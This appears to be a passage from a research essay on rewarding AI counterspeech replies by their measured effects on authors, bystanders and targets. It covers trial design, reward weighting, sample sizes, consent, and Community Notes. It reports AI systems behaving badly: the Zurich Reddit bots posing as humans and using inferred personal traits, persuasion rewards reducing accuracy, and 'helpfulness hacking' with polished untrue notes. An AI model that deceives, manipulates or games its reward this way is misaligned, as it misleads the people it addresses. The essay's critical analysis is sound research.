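An outcome-grounded reward would require measuring how replies affect people, training the model on those effects and then measuring again. Researchers would first collect posts and have people confirm that each one is hateful. The model would write a reply to every post, and a checker would approve or reject each reply. Researchers would then choose at random which of the posts with approved replies received them. In the Polish trial of replies about Ukrainian refugees, a badly written reply removed a post from the treated group only. Checking replies before random assignment keeps the groups comparable, because a rejected reply removes the post from the whole trial.

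Researchers would then assign some posts to no reply and the others to different types of reply, such as a question, a correction or a story. All the posts in one thread should get the same assignment, since a reply to one comment can influence people arguing under another. For each audience, they would include some measurements in the reward and exclude others.

| Audience | Measured for the reward | Kept for the final test |
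|---|---|---|
| Author | Deletion, and hateful posts over four weeks | Hateful posts over six months, including coded ones, as judged by people |
| Bystanders | Warmth towards migrants, and whether they object to the comment | How they treat a migrant in a task some weeks later |
| Targets | Whether they feel that other readers support them | Whether they feel safe and still take part in the forum |

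Recruited panels could supply most of the data on bystanders and targets by reading real threads with the reply randomly included or left out. Panelists need a chance to write comments, because earlier experiments found that actual objections can rise even when stated intentions to object do not.

With these data, researchers can estimate the effect of reply x in context c on audience k:

Δ_k(x, c) = E[Y_k | reply x, c] − E[Y_k | no reply, c]

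Higher values of Y_k mean less harm. A reward model would learn to predict Δ_k from the text of the post and the reply. When it ranks several replies to the same post, the second term is the same for all of them and cancels out. The group without replies is still needed, because otherwise the system could pick the least harmful of five harmful replies and have no data showing that not replying was better.

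Training would follow the usual method, including the KL penalty. Researchers would then run a new randomized trial in which new participants receive no reply, a reply from the untrained model, or a reply from the trained one. If the measurements used in the reward improve but those kept out of it don't, the model has only learned to improve the measurements it was rewarded for. Researchers could repeat the trial at several strengths of training to find where the real benefit peaks. They would also have to refit the reward model periodically, because a trained model writes replies unlike those in the original data.

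### Writing down the reward

The reward for a reply could be a weighted sum over the three audiences:

R(x, c) = w_A·Δ_A(x, c) + w_B·Δ_B(x, c) + w_T·Δ_T(x, c)

The letters stand for author, bystanders and targets. The sum counts only if every factual claim in the reply passes a fact-check and the reply is not manipulative.

Accuracy should be a constraint rather than a term in the sum, because in a sum a high score on one quality can offset a low score on another. In CoARL's three-classifier reward, politeness could offset agreement with the hateful comment. If accuracy were a fourth term, a lie could be persuasive enough to outweigh the penalty for inaccuracy, and rewards for persuasion have already made some models less accurate. An example with invented effects, in standard deviations, shows how the weights and constraints work.

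| Reply to the housing comment | Author | Bystanders | Targets | R, equal weights | R, weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two nurses on the night shift | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.117 | 0.070 |
| "Your employer can read this" | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.033 | 0.115 |
| A made-up statistic | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | excluded (0.150) | excluded (0.080) |

With equal weights, the story about the nurses scores highest once the reply with the false statistic is excluded. If the effect on the author gets 80 percent of the weight, the warning about his employer scores highest, although it leaves the nurse slightly worse off. A developer could prevent that by excluding any reply that is expected to harm the people it defends. Someone also has to decide whether Δ_B is an average or a total. If it is a total, a trivial effect on each of 300 readers could outweigh a serious injury to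 one nurse.

Manipulation is harder to check than accuracy. A workable rule might ban false identities, threats and the use of personal traits inferred from someone's posting history. It could also require that the reply still work if the reader knew who sent it and why. A true story about two nurses meets that requirement. The warning about the employer is a borderline case because it is accurate but works by intimidation.

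Experiments can't determine the weights, because they express how much one person's harm matters compared with another's. The organisation that deploys the model has to choose them, publish them and answer for them. Platforms earn money from engagement and governments have an interest in quieting their opponents, so neither should decide alone. Members of the groups under attack have the best claim to set the floor and the weight on targets, because they live with the result. If nobody chooses, the weights come from whatever was easiest to measure, which so far has usually been the author's account.

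### How many people it takes

In the control group of Bär and colleagues' trial, 7.13 percent of authors deleted their post. Suppose a better reply raises that to 8.13 percent. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two deletion rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The bracket is 0.141 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so each group needs about 11,000 people. With about 530 per group, as in that trial, researchers could reliably detect only a rise of about five points or a fall of about four.

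A one-point difference in deletion between two replies is a realistic target. Perspective messages raised deletion by 3.6 points compared with no reply, and two competent replies will usually differ by less than that. At the rate Hangartner and colleagues found suitable tweets, collecting two groups of 11,000 would take six to eleven months.

The outcome of a single reply gives almost no information about the reply's effect. Out of 1,000 comment authors who received the better reply, about 81 would delete their comments, compared with about 71 without it. If the reply never discourages anyone from deleting, it caused only about 10 of those 81 deletions. So when an author deletes a comment after receiving the reply, there is only about a one in eight chance that the reply was the reason. A tailored reply goes to one person once, so nobody can average its effect over many recipients.

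Pooling avoids this problem by scoring features that many replies share. Researchers could independently randomize whether each reply asks a question, whether it names the group under attack and whether it tells a story. Half of the 22,000 replies would contain a question, so the trial could detect a one-point effect of questions, and the same 22,000 people could be used to test the other two features. A reward model does something similar with features it learns from the data. Undeserved credit falls equally on every type of reply, so it cancels out over enough people. Pooling assumes, however, that replies with the same features have similar effects, and checking this takes far more data. Researchers would need about four times as many people to find out whether questions work one point better under posts about housing than under posts about religion.

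Bandit algorithms begin by sending each type of reply equally often, then shift towards the types with the best results so far. A type with a poor record might soon go to 2 percent of authors instead of 10, so fewer people receive bad replies and more of the data comes from the more promising types. But if the two leading types differ by one point, telling them apart still takes roughly as many people as before. The algorithm also needs quick results. Deletions often happen within hours, whereas four-week counts of hateful posts would leave it acting on month-old information. Using deletions alone would avoid that delay, but the algorithm would again be optimising a surrogate.

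### Consent and deception

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how University of Zurich researchers tested AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The experiment ran for about four months, ending in March 2025. The poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. For each post, models wrote 16 candidate replies, a language model picked a winner in a knockout tournament, and an account that appeared human posted it. Some replies drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history.

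| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Models given only the post | 17% |
| Models given the post and inferred personal traits | 18% |
| Model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

The fine-tuned model learned from recorded successes and did about half as well as the others. That fits the problem with rewards learned from conversation records, but the fine-tuned version also used a different mix of models, so the training may not be the cause. The comparison with ordinary users is weaker because the researchers didn't assign those users' comments at random. They also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts because someone had deleted them, possibly after reading the reply.

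Nobody in the community had agreed to take part. Moderators announced the "unauthorized experiment" after the researchers disclosed it, and Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. Peter G. Kirchschlaeger, an ethics professor, objected that the people involved were neither adequately informed nor asked for explicit consent (University of Lucerne, 2025, *Nau.ch*). The researchers abandoned the study after 1,783 comments and a public backlash (The Decoder, *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*).

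Researchers running field trials of counterspeech have also mostly hidden the experiment from participants, so that people would behave as they normally do. Bär and colleagues at least told people afterwards and let them withdraw. But a one-off trial with a few hundred people per group is easier to defend than a training loop that experiments on tens of thousands of people indefinitely. Asking for consent first has a drawback too, since most of the Reddit users whom Foote and colleagues invited never took part, and those who did were probably not the most hostile.

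A compromise would be to label the bot, get agreement from the platform and the community's moderators, state in the forum's rules that trials take place, and let any member opt out. The results would then apply to a labelled bot in a forum that had accepted it, which is also the only setting in which such a model could properly be used.

### Access to data and a stable measure of hate

In practice, a platform controls the data on outcomes that occur there. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) note in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X prohibits using its API or content to train or fine-tune a foundation model. An outside team could therefore measure deletions on X and publish the results, but would need X's permission to fine-tune a general language model on them.

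The measure of hate also has to stay the same. Gennaro and colleagues relied on the Perspective classifier, which Google's Jigsaw unit runs. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service's last day is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to a replacement. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for research that used the service for measurement. If a new classifier catches fewer slurs than the old one, the model being trained will seem to have improved on the day of the switch. Using a fixed version of an open classifier would avoid that, but people should regularly label a sample of posts to see whether hate has moved into words the classifier misses.

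Browser extensions let researchers run experiments on consenting users without the platform's cooperation. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used one to change which posts 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, two of which used Perspective's scores.

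Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. The trial found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 17,000 people in each to reliably detect an effect of 0.03 SD. Stray and colleagues needed fewer partly because they surveyed people beforehand and compared changes, which removes much of the difference between individuals.

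The team had budgeted $20 per installation to recruit participants, but advertisements cost $50 to $90 per installation, according to *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. Recruiting the planned 15,000 people that way would have cost between $750,000 and $1.35 million instead of $300,000, so the team turned to market research companies. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, and the final survey received 3,739 responses.

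A browser extension would suit two of the three audiences, the thread's readers and migrants. It could show the woman's reply to half the consenting readers of the housing thread and hide it from the rest, then ask both groups for their views on migrants. Nobody would have to post anything new or deceive anyone in the thread. Migrants who joined the panel could tell researchers how the exchange made them feel. The extension would reveal little about the reply's effect on the man, who is unlikely to install it, and would miss everyone who reads on a phone app.

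### Community Notes as a working comparison

The nearest thing to this design already in use is Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the model behind this, which predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

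r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The average rating is μ, and i_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The product f_u·f_n measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The note's score is i_n, the part of its appeal that viewpoint doesn't explain.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean left and 20 lean right. Everyone on the left likes the first note, and nobody on the right does. The second note pleases 80 percent of each side. Both notes have 80 percent approval overall, so a reward for popularity would treat them as equal. If the model places the two sides at −1 and +1, viewpoint explains the split over the first note. If we ignore the model's other terms, the first note scores 0.5, halfway between the two sides' approval rates, and the second scores 0.8.

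Li and colleagues proposed training language models on this score. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, calculate i_n from the predictions and use it as the reward. They warned that a model might learn "helpfulness hacking", producing polished but untrue notes that raters like, or settle into a bland, inoffensive style.

A related system, the Community Writer, built by X's parent company SpaceXAI, uses two versions of the language model Grok, an ordinary one and one trained further on what raters found helpful. In June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that raters approved for public display. It can decline to write a note, and it withdraws notes whose early ratings are poor. A counterspeech system could usefully do both. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a separate AI writer for three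 months. Raters near the political centre scored its notes about 0.10 higher than people's notes on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right.

Researchers have also measured how notes affect engagement. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared each post that received a public note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by 46 percent and likes by 44 percent. Reposts over a post's whole life fell by only 12 percent, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimates that notes displayed within two hours would have cut reposts by 53 percent.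 However, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions one team that found a 61 percent reduction in spread in one analysis and no effect on engagement in a later one.

Community Notes has a reward and a measured effect, but nobody has connected them. The AI writer learns from ratings. The estimates of the effect on sharing come from notes published two years before AI writers joined. They compare posts with and without a note, so they don't show whether a note with a higher score reduces sharing more than one that barely qualifies. X could find out by withholding a random fraction of approved notes for a few hours. It ran a randomized test when it launched the programme, and found that notes made people 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost a misleading post.

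Agreement across viewpoints may also be a worse guide for counterspeech than for corrections. Two political camps can agree that a photograph is five years old. But if one camp dislikes migrants, a reply that firmly defends migrants will split the raters and score badly, while "let's all be respectful" will score well. The nurse's opinion would count no more than any other user's.

### Objections to optimising behaviour at all

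A reply written to produce a result tries to steer the man instead of answering him. The woman also wants to change his mind, and nobody thinks that wrong, but she gives reasons she believes, and he can see who is talking to him. A trained model has no such restraint unless someone builds it in, and it may find methods of influence that no one chose or would recognise. The constraints on accuracy and manipulation address this only as far as people can enforce them. The objection is therefore stronger against rewarding silence or deletion, which intimidation can produce, than against rewarding a more accurate belief about who rents the flats.

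Someone also has to define hate, and the same system could be used to quiet other kinds of speech. A government that classed its critics as hateful could run the same trials and train the same reward. Published weights and outside audits would make such misuse easier to see in countries that allow audits, but would do little elsewhere. Keeping counterspeech researchers from using the method wouldn't stop anyone else from using it, since the work on political persuasion is already public.

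Randomly leaving some hateful posts unanswered may seem unfair to their targets, but it wrongs no one at present, because most such posts get no reply anyway and nobody knows which replies help. This defence weakens as models become able to answer every post and the evidence improves. Trials should then compare two kinds of reply, with no posts left unanswered, as medical trials compare two treatments once one is known to work.

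A developer might accept these replies and still use measured effects only as a test, rather than as a reward, which a model trained in some other way must pass before deployment. Comparing that model with its untrained version and with silence would take about 33,000 authors to detect a one-point difference in deletion. The model could not learn from the outcomes, but an improvement in them would be easier to believe because no model had been trained to produce it.
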